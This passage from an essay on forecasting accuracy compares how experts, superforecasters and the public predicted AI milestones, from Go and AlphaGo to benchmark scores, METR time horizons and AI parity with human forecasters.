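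Tetlock's later work was more encouraging about forecasting skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. By keeping score, its organizers could identify people who did much better than the baseline, the best of whom became known as superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days away. Nobody has shown that the skill extends to events forty years away, like the one whose date Simon tried to predict.

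### Comparing experts with outsiders on AI

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied almost the same question about AI that is considered here about chess. From 257 predictions, they took 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared the experts' predictions with everyone else's. They reported that the two sets looked alike, but that result rested on the misread spreadsheet column that Grace later found. Even with the right column, they couldn't have determined which group was more accurate, because human-level AI did not yet exist.

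Such predictions also come from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser examined a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of such circles influence one another, so dozens of similar dates may represent only a few independent opinions.

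Muehlhauser also found that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had become wary of optimistic predictions, partly because earlier ones had failed. These failures gave researchers some feedback, but only once in a generation, so they could learn to give later dates without learning how much later the dates should be.

### Go: both groups too late

After 1997, Go became the usual example of a game that machines could not play well. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

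Computer scientists had expected to wait longer. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best of its time, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years to beat a top player, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Measured against the Lee match, his signed error is +8 years and his wait ratio is 5, the same ratio as Bent Larsen's in 1993. DeepMind wrote in its *Nature* paper that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The company had an interest in making its result look surprising, but Coulom's answer supports the claim.

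Go professionals are harder to score because few of them gave dates. Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen its games against Fan Hui, but they were five months old and the program had improved since. Kasparov had made a similar mistake before the 1997 rematch. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast but neither a professional player nor an AI researcher, said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans at Go. It took 19, so his estimate was 81 years too long, or 5.3 times the actual wait.

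In 1997 John Tromp, a computer scientist and strong amateur Go player, made a bet like Levy's, wagering $1,000 that no program would beat him in a Go match by the end of 2010. He won the bet with a 4–0 victory but lost 3–1 to the program Zen in January 2012. Lee lost only four years after Tromp, whereas Kasparov lost more than seven years after Levy.

Progress sped up because the method changed. DeepMind combined search with neural networks, which learn from examples, and trained them to suggest promising moves and judge positions. People who doubted that search alone would be enough for Go were therefore largely right, but they did not expect machines to acquire something like a master's judgment so soon. The few known forecasts suggest that specialists on both sides expected success later than it came, whereas chess programmers had been divided.

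### AI specialists who were too cautious

More systematic evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. In 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. The first three results are scores on standard tests for language models. MATH uses competition problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

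| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the specialists gave about a one-in-twelve chance to a mathematical result that AI systems achieved three years later. They erred in the opposite direction from Simon, who expected too much too soon. They were still less surprised than the superforecasters, so knowing the field seems to have helped.

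The climate questions make that conclusion less certain. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists were again further off. The specialists expected more progress than the generalists in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Similarly, computer scientists may have forecast machine chess better than chess players did because they expected more of the machines, which went on to succeed.

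Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they lost to a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts was a large improvement on a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat the formula. The Edmonton survey was similar: its median was a good forecast despite some very late answers, and a simple extension of the ratings did at least as well. (The Institute adds that simple formulas had an advantage because many of its questions concerned rare events or slow changes.)

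### The panel surveys of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Institute began surveying a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A "typical expert opinion" therefore leaves out a wide range of views.

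The table shows the median answers to four questions about AI performance. METR, a research organization, measures a model's time horizon by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Here the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
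| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| Longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| First METR time horizon of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | open in May 2026 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' ForecastBench score | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | probably level in July 2026 |

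The programming forecast proved wrong almost immediately. The median expert did not expect a score of 33 percent until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score after it closed.

A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The experts' forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems. By the standard-error formula used for chess matches, GPT-5.2's score is consistent with a true success rate from about 10 to 57 percent. The forecast was wrong, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how badly the experts had underestimated the models.

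The forecasts of METR's time horizon have held up better so far, although they also look low. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result passed the public's forecast for the whole year and covered more than four-fifths of the gain the experts expected. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have seen the result before they answered.

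### Forecasters asked about their own defeat

The ForecastBench question is the closest modern equivalent of asking grandmasters about machine chess, because superforecasters predicted when a machine would beat them at their own skill. They gave the earliest date of the three groups, whereas the grandmasters mostly gave late dates or said "never".

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling superforecasters "bullish". Good Judgment has an interest because it sells their predictions, but it quotes real reservations. Many of the test's questions concern weather, sports and finance, where machines benefit from access to data. The organizers also enter new AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Some superforecasters thought the test was easy to beat for these reasons, which was partly why they predicted an early date.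 Chess players seldom made the similar distinction between winning a match and being the better player, though Kramnik did afterward.

In July 2026 the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. If that counts as the event, the superforecasters' forecast was two years too late, the experts' four and the public's seven. But matching the superforecasters is less than beating them, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024 while the machines keep improving.

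Competitions run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid that problem, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place, Hindustan Times reports. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

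Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true at the time, but he now considers the models close to human performance. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he is not a neutral judge. He had also suspected that language models might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he abandoned that view within a year, after they solved important open problems in mathematics.
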